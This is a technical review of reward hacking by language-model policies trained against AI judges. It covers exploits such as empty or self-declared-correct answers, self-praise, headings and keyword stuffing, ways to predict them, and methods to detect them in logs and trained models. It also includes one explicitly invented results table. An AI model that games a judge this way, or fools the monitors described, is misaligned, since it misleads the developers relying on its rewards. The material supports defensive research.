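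### Predicting the first flaw a policy exploits

Testing a judge on strange answers shows which ones it accepts, but a policy can only be rewarded for answers it actually writes. Lyu and colleagues combine both factors in a quantity they call exposure:

$$E = N \times p \times f$$

N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, and p is the share of its answers that follow a given pattern before reinforcement learning begins. The judge's error rate for the pattern, f, is the share of problems on which it wrongly accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training.

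One of their runs used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge and had two main patterns. In one, the answer claims that "advanced algorithms" have shown it to be correct. The policy wrote this in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. In the other, the answer declares itself correct and promises a proof. The policy wrote this in only 0.59% of its answers, but the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

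$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

The policy began exploiting the claim about algorithms at step 60. Exposure correctly predicts this, whereas the judge's error rate alone predicts that the policy would exploit the promised proof.

The main experiment had 36 runs, each with 300 steps of GRPO, that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with whole-number answers. In each run, the only reward came from one of seven AI judges. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, most of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that followed it, were wrong, and still got past the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up for two evaluations in a row. A rule-based checker decided which answers were wrong, and the policy never received its results.

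Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares four ways of predicting this exploitation. The AUROC column covers only the 24 runs with the study's four core judges. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
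| Judge's error rate for the pattern | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

The error rate has a high AUROC because it rules out the many patterns that the judge almost never accepts. It is a much less accurate predictor among the remaining patterns, where what the policy tends to produce matters. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest error rate nor the highest production rate.

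The figure for ordinary accuracy is below 0.5, so exploitation was somewhat more common with the more accurate judges. This comparison includes only four judges, so the pattern may not hold generally, but it fits what Huang and colleagues found. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges, starting each pair of runs from the same policy. The improved judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in one.

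Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation started. A pattern with twice the exposure earns rewards about twice as fast, and in the data its exploitation began after about half as many steps.

### Why hard problems made exploitation more likely

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. Lyu and colleagues also ran 12 experiments on easier problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight, and none led to exploitation. This was true even though some patterns had higher exposures on the easier problems than patterns that the policy exploited on hard ones.

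The likely reason is that GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has eight answers, the advantage of an accepted answer is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (This version of GRPO calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which makes advantages slightly smaller than in the formula given earlier.) If an empty answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.47. If the judge also accepts five real solutions, the same empty answer has an advantage of only 0.54.

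Early in training, the judges vulnerable to these patterns accepted about 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, each undeserved reward pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

A pattern also spreads only if it gets more reward than the policy's other answers do on average. Suppose the judge accepts an empty answer half the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, the empty answer does better than average and becomes more common. On easy problems, where the judge accepts nearly two-thirds, the empty answer does worse than average and becomes rarer, because honest work gets more reward.

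This also explains one failed prediction. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw, and predicted which pattern the policy would exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were right in three runs, while those based on the judge's error rate were right in none. In the remaining run, the pattern predicted from exposure had an error rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage and didn't spread.

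Blocking a single pattern was a weak defense. When the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy found another only 10 to 20 steps later than before. Blocking the pattern with the highest error rate didn't change which one the policy exploited first.

Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first flaw. In six runs, a second pattern later spread, and each time it had a higher error rate than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often. A long training run may therefore end with a flaw that the judge accepts very often, provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

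The easy and hard sets contained different mixes of sources, so they may have differed in more than difficulty, which weakens the comparison. The advantages differed by a similar amount among problems from a single source, but the researchers didn't train on such a set.

### Do policies find these flaws without help?

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers followed any of the 14 patterns before special training. Even if a judge had accepted every such answer, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited first. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by first training the policy on examples that contained them. Three of the 36 main runs had no planted patterns, and none of those three runs led to exploitation within 300 steps.

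In the other main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of those examples, far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. The researchers then ran six more with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the prediction based on exposure would differ from the one based on either the error rate or the production rate. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that exposure predicted.

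This is strong evidence that both factors determine which flaw a policy exploits first, but it provides little evidence about how often policies find flaws by themselves, because the researchers set the starting rates. The policy was also small, and a larger one might write odd answers that none of the 14 patterns covers. Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to write empty openers even though they didn't intend to teach it to, so planting the behavior isn't always necessary.

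### Rewarding specific words, tone, format and self-praise

An empty answer is easy to recognize as wrong. A cue such as a friendly closing line is harder to deal with because it can appear in a good answer. Wang and colleagues studied cues of this kind in an environment called CHERRL, where the researchers choose the judge's bias. The reward is

$$R = J + \alpha b$$

where J is a normal AI judge's score from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments used α = 0.5, so the feature was worth as much as half the quality scale. Because the researchers recorded J separately, they could see whether quality rose along with the reward.

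Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. They ran four experiments on each dataset, each rewarding a different feature: specific words, a blessing or similarly warm phrase, self-praise, or a fixed format. Six of the eight experiments led to reward hacking.

The researchers dated the start of hacking from two signals: a growing gap between R and J, and a rising share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The table also shows how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began.

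| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful answers contain it, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is not associated with success, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful answers.

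Within each task, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task makes a feature more common when it tends to appear in good answers, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner. But the features discovered early had ratios close to 1, so they had almost no association with success. The data better fit a slightly different explanation: self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, and their low scores made the policy less likely to use it.

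How often the policy produces each feature at the start could also explain the pattern. An odds ratio doesn't show how common a feature is, and a policy that almost never praises itself has few chances to earn the bonus. Wang and colleagues say rarity probably explains why no hacking occurred in the other two settings, which rewarded warm phrases in VerInstruct and a fixed format in HealthBench. An explanation based on exposure would predict the same result. Comparing the two explanations would require features that are equally common at the start but have different odds ratios.

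### How quickly a cue spreads after discovery

In five of the six settings, the frequency of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the first 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was the fixed format in VerInstruct, which was also the feature Qwen3-4B had the most trouble producing on request.

The researchers then changed the size of the bonus. In HealthBench, hacking with specific words began earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 133 when α was 0.3, step 91 when it was 0.5 and step 70 when it was 1.0. In VerInstruct, though, the share of answers with the format feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size tested.

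Wang and colleagues conclude that how fast a feature spreads depends on how easily the policy can produce it and hardly at all on the size of the bonus. The results for specific words support this less clearly, since their share took 29 steps to rise from 20% to 60% with the smallest bonus but 18 and 20 steps with the larger ones. GRPO may explain why a large increase in the bonus had so little effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the bonus unless the answers also differ in quality.

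Hacking also reduced what the policies gained from training. The next table gives IFBench scores for policies trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for policies trained on HealthBench. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Policy | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
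| Bonus for format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Bonus for tone | No hacking | 43.2 |

The policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 47.4 without the bonus and well below the untrained model's 42.8. The other two HealthBench policies scored slightly higher than the untrained model, so a developer with no unbiased run for comparison wouldn't have noticed a problem from their scores.

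Some benchmarks did not show the damage at all. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the habits the policy had learned.

The normal judge's score, J, only approximates true quality. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps by hand, and J differed from their scores by 0.095 on average. J was accurate enough to show the hacking because this difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5. A much weaker bias would be harder to separate from the judge's ordinary errors, and real biases toward length or lists may well be weaker. CHERRL did not test length or hedging.

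### Length and headings in preference training

Evidence on length comes from preference training instead of reinforcement learning. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from two small models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In one version of the data, the larger model's answer was always labeled better, and in the other, GPT-4o chose the better answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs.

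The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. Its average score across 11 benchmarks was similar (62.9, compared with 63.4), but it did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length. Geng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels made the model wordier than it was before training. In the version based on model size, the preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. Those labels may have taught the model to write shorter answers, which would create a gap even if GPT-4o had no preference about length.

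A simpler experiment from the same study shows that a policy can exaggerate a cue far beyond its training examples. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it wrote 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1, about as many as before training.

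The policy learned that answers with more headings were preferred and began using more than three, although no preferred answer it had seen had more than three. A small but consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers was enough to cause this, so a developer who checks that preferred answers look reasonable could miss the problem. The effect might be more limited with an AI judge, because its labels would also depend on quality, while these labels depended only on the number of headings.

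### A word that spread through ChatGPT

The best-documented case from a commercial product concerns the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

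To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored answers that contained them. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a prompted AI judge or a reward model.

The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. As mentions increased under the Nerdy personality, they increased at nearly the same relative rate without it. The habit also entered another model's training data, as OpenAI found many answers with these words in the examples it later used to train GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun.

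This resembles the rewarded words in CHERRL, except that nobody planted the preference. It is milder than most reward hacking, because an occasional mention of a goblin does little harm and the reward was meant to encourage a playful style. OpenAI's comparison doesn't show why the reward favored the words. It may have responded to the words themselves, or to livelier answers that happened to contain them.

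Optimization can also exploit a scoring system's default behavior. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that improved a judge's measured accuracy by deleting its grading instructions. Without them, the software gave every item a default score that happened to be closer to the human average.

### What changes when confidence enters the reward

Exposure counts every wrongful acceptance equally. If a developer gives confident verdicts more weight, a flaw's influence also depends on the judge's confidence in its wrong verdicts. Suppose a policy produces patterns A and B equally often. The judge accepts A on 60% of problems with an average confidence weight of 0.2, and B on 30% with an average weight of 0.9. A would earn twice as much reward as B if verdicts were unweighted, but weighting gives A an average of 0.12 per answer and B 0.27, so the policy would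 probably exploit B first.

Confidence weighting would therefore protect against a flaw only if the judge were unsure when it made the mistake. Results from Zhao and colleagues indirectly suggest that it may not be. They had judges reason before each verdict and took the majority of five. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted the empty answers 95.5% of the time, more often than with a single verdict and no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues don't report how large the majorities were, but a rate that high suggests the runs rarely disagreed.

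As described earlier, rewards based on the judge's probabilities can favor a surface cue when every answer in a group passes. The same can happen on hard questions when every answer fails. Suppose the judge gives each of seven wrong answers a 1% chance of being correct and an empty opener a 5% chance. With these probabilities as rewards, the opener's advantage is 2.47, the same as if the judge had accepted the opener and rejected the other seven answers.

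A judge that never accepts an empty answer could therefore still train a policy to write one. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the small judge xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy trained on its yes-or-no verdicts exploited any of them. Since xVerify is an open model, researchers could measure the probability it assigns to accepting each pattern and repeat the runs with that probability as the reward. If a policy then exploited a pattern, the cause would be the judge's confidence, because its verdicts on those patterns were almost always right.

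## Detecting exploitation in training records and trained models

A rising reward can mean that a policy's answers are improving or that the policy is exploiting its judge. An exposure audit like the one by Lyu and colleagues can predict before training which flaw a policy will exploit first. Once training starts, a developer has to look for exploitation in the logs, in a second measure of quality, in the policy's reasoning or in edited versions of its answers. Most published methods track verdicts or scores, and none follows a prompted judge's confidence through training.

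### What training logs can reveal

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for reward hacking and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred. The agent sees each prompt and answer, the training step, the grading criteria and the total score, but not how much of the score came from the planted bonus. It can read answers from any step, run statistical checks and write its own analysis code. In a typical successful search, it compares early and late answers, picks out a suspicious habit and narrows down when that habit became common.

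The table compares its estimates with reference dates, which the researchers calculated from the hidden bonus and the frequency of the rewarded feature. The table also includes a general coding agent (Claude Code with an Opus model) and a simpler monitor, which reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 steps but can't compare steps.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding agent | Simple monitor |
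|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alert |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alert |

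The detection agent found hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit spread so gradually that the reference range covers 142 steps. The simple monitor missed three runs whether or not the researchers also showed it the scores. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer, so a monitor has to compare answers over time to notice it spreading.

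The agent was less reliable at naming the cue. In the HealthBench run that rewarded specific words, the agent reported "length inflation", although its evidence included the rewarded phrase, "feel free". A developer who trusted that label might have corrected for length and left the reward for specific words in place.

These tests can't show how often the agent raises false alarms, because every run contained hacking. Wang and colleagues also had runs without hacking, which could have provided a first estimate. They used at least one of the six test runs while developing the agent, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower. In that earlier use, a version of the agent built on a different model compared mainly the first and last checkpoints and dated the hacking to step 631 instead of step 116.

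### Checking the judge against a second measure

A developer can also compare the judge's scores with a trusted check not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

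For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because the stronger judge may simply be stricter. They look for scores that move in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause. This is good evidence of exploitation, but the test can fail if both judges respond to the same cue. Let Q be the true quality of the policy's answers, s the share of them that contain a cue, and J and G the average scores from the training judge and the second judge:

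$$J = Q + b_J\,s, \qquad G = Q + b_G\,s$$

Suppose true quality falls from 60 to 55 while the share of answers with headings rises from 20% to 80%. If headings add 30 points with the training judge and 20 with the second, the training judge's score J rises from 66 to 79 and the second judge's score G rises from 64 to 71, even though the answers have become worse. If headings added 30 points with both judges, there would be no gap between J and G.

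Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ran into a similar problem when they used a reward model to evaluate seven versions of an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward model's scores followed answer length almost exactly, from 4.9 for the version that averaged 310 tokens to 6.7 for the one that averaged 383. They concluded that they couldn't use these scores to separate quality from length.

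Comparing the second judge with people helps only if the sample is broad enough. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 directories, but on the full set of 54 repositories it matched them 51.9% of the time. In the same project, an automatic prompt optimizer exploited a judge's preference for certain keywords by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. A gold judge that agreed with people before training may therefore need to be checked again on the policy's later answers.

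Yang and colleagues also tried to make the judge harder to exploit by removing a random part of the grading criteria at each step. With about half the criteria removed, the science policy's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Most of the decline remained, but the smaller drop suggests that some of the exploitation depended on criteria the policy could satisfy the same way every time.

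### When the policy settles on its answer too early

Another method uses the trained model's confidence in its own answer, not the judge's confidence in a verdict. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model solving a problem honestly should become more confident as it works, whereas a model taking a shortcut may settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it.

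To measure this, they interrupt the policy after each step of its reasoning and make it begin its final answer. Its commitment at that point is

$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the probability of token i coming next. C is 0 when the policy is certain of the next token and −0.69 when it is split evenly between two. The researchers then calculate the area under the curve of C over the whole chain of reasoning, which is higher when the policy commits early.

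Researchers trained policies on math problems with a checker that accepted correct answers and also any number divisible by 5. One policy correctly worked out that the answer was the sum of 1 and 15, then gave 15. The researchers labeled an answer a shortcut if it passed only because of this flaw. Across three small models, early commitment separated shortcuts from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in math. The AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77 on code problems with a similar flaw.

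In math, GPT-4o read the written reasoning to look for shortcuts and did much worse than the commitment measure. Its F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 for the commitment measure. Asking one of the policies how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing.

Early commitment doesn't prove that a policy is cheating, because a model that already knows the answer to an easy question will also commit early. The experiments used difficult math problems, which makes this explanation less likely. Detection was also harder when a policy had only begun to use a shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

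The method is poorly suited to detecting exploitation of most surface cues. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on math and code, and they note that it doesn't cover a preference for long answers. A policy that solves a problem honestly and then pads the explanation would show a normal rise in confidence.

### Comparing answers at equal length

Length-controlled win rates began as a correction to a benchmark that models could easily exploit. The original AlpacaEval reported only a raw win rate against a baseline model, and longer answers tended to win. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

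Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified notation, the probability that a model beats the baseline on instruction x is

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\text{SD}(\Delta L)}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

where θ is the model's overall advantage, ΔL is the difference in length, and φ is how strongly length affects the result. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting ΔL to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's results ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with model rankings on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

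The models that lost the most places were open models trained with human feedback. That fits the hypothesis that they had exploited the judge's preference for length, although Dubois and colleagues didn't examine how those models were trained.

Researchers still use the measure, including in the 2025 and 2026 studies of score margins described earlier. A developer can detect exploitation by comparing the gain in the raw win rate with the gain in the controlled rate. In the DICE experiment without a length penalty, for example, the raw rate rose much more than the controlled rate.

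The formula suggests a weakness when every answer is much longer than the baseline's. Suppose a policy's answers are 4,000 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The tanh term is nearly constant, at 0.995 for a difference of 3,000 characters and 0.9999 for a difference of 5,000, so the regression can't distinguish a length bonus from a real advantage in quality. Because the method is designed to keep the estimated effect of length small, it would probably attribute much of the bonus to quality.

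Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They tested Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO. DPO still improved the win rate, but by less than on the original AlpacaEval, so part of the apparent improvement depended on longer answers. They also found that GPT-4 preferred an answer to the same answer pasted three times, so the judge was probably rewarding the extra information in longer answers, not the length alone.

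A developer can test other cues by editing the trained policy's answers and having them judged again. Ferrara and colleagues did this with Markdown formatting. DPO had raised a 500-million-parameter policy's average score by 0.68. When they removed all Markdown from the answers produced before and after training, the gain was 0.53. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on formatting, and the difference of 0.15 is small enough to be due to chance. Length is harder to isolate this way, because removing words can also remove content.

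### What corrections reveal about remaining bias

If a correction makes answers shorter, the policy may still have a bias toward length, or it may have acquired a new bias. Ferrara and colleagues developed BA-DPO, a version of DPO that estimates the bias, and a way to check how much of it remains. Their labels came from human or simulated annotators, but the mathematics would also apply to labels from AI judges.

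For a pair labeled by annotator k, their loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(u + \theta_k d)$$

where u is the policy's margin from ordinary DPO and θ_k is the annotator's estimated bias. The value of d is 1 if only the preferred answer has the cue, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 otherwise. If an answer wins partly because of the annotator's bias, the bias term accounts for some of the win and the policy learns less from it.

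The researchers look for remaining bias using the held-out gap. They measure how accurately the trained policy's implicit reward predicts annotators' choices on new pairs, then subtract the accuracy on pairs where the cue doesn't differ from the accuracy on pairs where it does. A policy that has learned the annotators' bias should predict better when the cue differs. The table shows results for length with the 500-million-parameter model.

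| Training | Average answer length in tokens | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 288.6 | Not measured |
| DPO | 384.5 | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias term | 341.3 | 0.019 |
| R-DPO, a length correction for DPO | 310.8 | −0.040 |
| SamPO, another length correction | 420.9 | 0.088 |

R-DPO prevented more of the lengthening than BA-DPO did, but its gap was negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO had reversed the bias instead of removing it, so the policy preferred shorter answers.

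That may be right, but an unbiased policy could also have a negative gap. Suppose a policy always favors the better answer, and annotators favor the better answer by 1.0 in log-odds. They agree with the policy 73% of the time when the answers are equally long. If they also favor longer answers by 1.0, they agree 88% of the time when the better answer is longer and 50% when it is shorter. The average is 69%, a gap of −0.04. Counting how often the policy's implicit reward favors the shorter answer would be a more direct test.

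The evidence of a new bias is clearer at R-DPO's originally published strength. The policy's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the length correction apparently raised its rate of Markdown use to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under DPO.

The held-out gap can also reveal a bias that hardly appears in the policy's writing. When Ferrara and colleagues tested Markdown, DPO raised its frequency only from 0.58 to 0.62, which is within the variation between runs, but the held-out gap was 0.066. The policy had apparently learned to prefer formatted answers without using much more formatting, so a developer who only counted lists and headings would have missed the bias.

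No analysis of the labels alone can determine how much of a shared preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels look the same whether a cue makes answers better by some amount or every annotator overrates answers with the cue by that amount. More judges with the same bias wouldn't help, so the developer needs outside evidence about quality.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measure remaining bias with pairs of answers that are equally good and differ only in the cue. An unbiased policy would have a margin of zero on each of these ties, so the average squared margin measures its reliance on the cue:

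$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

Here m_n is the margin on tie n and N is the number of ties. Zero is easier to interpret here than for the held-out gap, provided that the answers really are equally good. Squaring hides the direction of the bias, so a developer would also want the ordinary average of the margins, with the answer containing the cue always first in the subtraction.

The researchers used the size of these margins to choose extra training pairs. In one test, the safer of two answers was always labeled better, but it usually had more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. After training with the 500 ties with the largest margins, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose the safer answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% after training with 500 random ties. In a similar test with hotel recommendations, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. This suggests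 that large margins on ties indicate where a policy relies on a cue, although both tests used artificial correlations.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to reward models during training. It removes surface features such as formatting and filler from the preferred answer, then recalculates that answer's margin over the rejected one. Its sensitivity score adds the average change in the margin to a penalty for reversed verdicts, so it covers both confidence bias and verdict bias.

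Suppose the margin falls from 2 to 0.5 after the edit. The same answer still wins, but confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.62. The CW-PO formula would give the original pair a weight of 0.76 because its margin is large, while DynaCF would give the pair the minimum weight of 0.1 because most of that margin depends on surface features.

With Qwen3-4B as the reward model, this method raised accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 69.0% to 73.1%. When the researchers calculated sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy was 66.4%, lower than with no correction. The cues a reward model relies on can change as it learns, so an early test may not stay valid. Liu and colleagues didn't train policies with their reward models, so it is unknown whether the improvement would reduce exploitation.

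### A proposed test for confidence exploitation

Adding these methods to the training comparison outlined earlier could test whether confidence weighting teaches a policy to exploit a judge's confidence. The proposed test needs only the runs with confidence weights, equal weights and shuffled weights. At each checkpoint, every policy would answer the same 500 new prompts, and the judge would compare each answer with the starting policy's answer to that prompt. The judge would see each pair of answers in both orders, as in a swap test, so that position effects cancel.

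For every comparison, the researchers would record the judge's verdict and its confidence. They would preferably measure confidence through repeated runs or a stated probability, because token probabilities are often nearly constant. They would also measure each surface cue, including similarity to the judge's writing, and use a gold check to compare the quality of the two answers.

The first analysis is a regression at each checkpoint:

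$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = a + b\,q + \sum_j g_j s_j + e$$

Here c is the judge's confidence that the new answer is better, q is how much better it is according to the gold check, and s_j is how much more of cue j it has. The coefficient g_j estimates how strongly cue j raises the judge's confidence with q held fixed. The constant a is the intercept, and e is the part of c that the regression doesn't explain.

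The regression should include quality because better answers may also have more of a cue. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, train reward models with a penalty on the squared correlation between rewards and cues. That penalty doesn't adjust for quality, so it would also apply when a cue only accompanies better answers. Even a regression that includes quality can overstate a cue's effect if the gold check is noisy, because the cue may then account for some of the quality that the check missed.

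The researchers would therefore remove each cue from the new answers and have the judge compare them again. For lists, they could turn the items into ordinary sentences and ask blind raters to confirm that the answer is just as good. For length, they could use the same double rewriting as Bharadwaj and colleagues. They would count changed verdicts separately, because when the judge chooses the new answer both before and after the edit, only its confidence can have changed.

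The table gives invented results for lists at the final checkpoint, with two possible outcomes for the weighted policy. The confidence figures cover only comparisons where the judge chose the new answer both times.

| Measure | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | Confidence weights: exploitation | Confidence weights: no exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List items per answer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
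| Judge's confidence in the new answer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Confidence after removing lists | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Raters who prefer the new answer | 57% | 57% | 56% | 68% |

In both outcomes, confidence weighting raises the judge's confidence in the policy's answers. In the first, removing the lists eliminates nearly all of the extra confidence, and raters see no improvement. A regression coefficient of about 0.12 per list item would match this result, since nine items would raise confidence from 0.72 to 0.88. In the second outcome, the policy uses no more lists than the others, most of the extra confidence remains after the lists are removed, and raters prefer its answers more often.

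If the policy with shuffled weights also wrote nine list items per answer, the cause would be unequal weights in general, not the judge's confidence. If all three policies did, they would all be exploiting the judge's preference for lists, but confidence weighting wouldn't have made the problem worse.

In the exploitation example, removing lists lowers confidence by 0.16 for the weighted policy and 0.05 for the unweighted one, a difference of 0.11. If each drop varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.04 with three seeds per policy. Detecting a much smaller difference would take more seeds.

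The judge might also become more confident even though the gold check shows no improvement and removing the known cues changes little. It could then be responding to an unmeasured cue. To look for one, the researchers could compare early and late answers for new habits, as the CHERRL detection agent does, then edit out each suspicious habit and have the judge compare the answers again.
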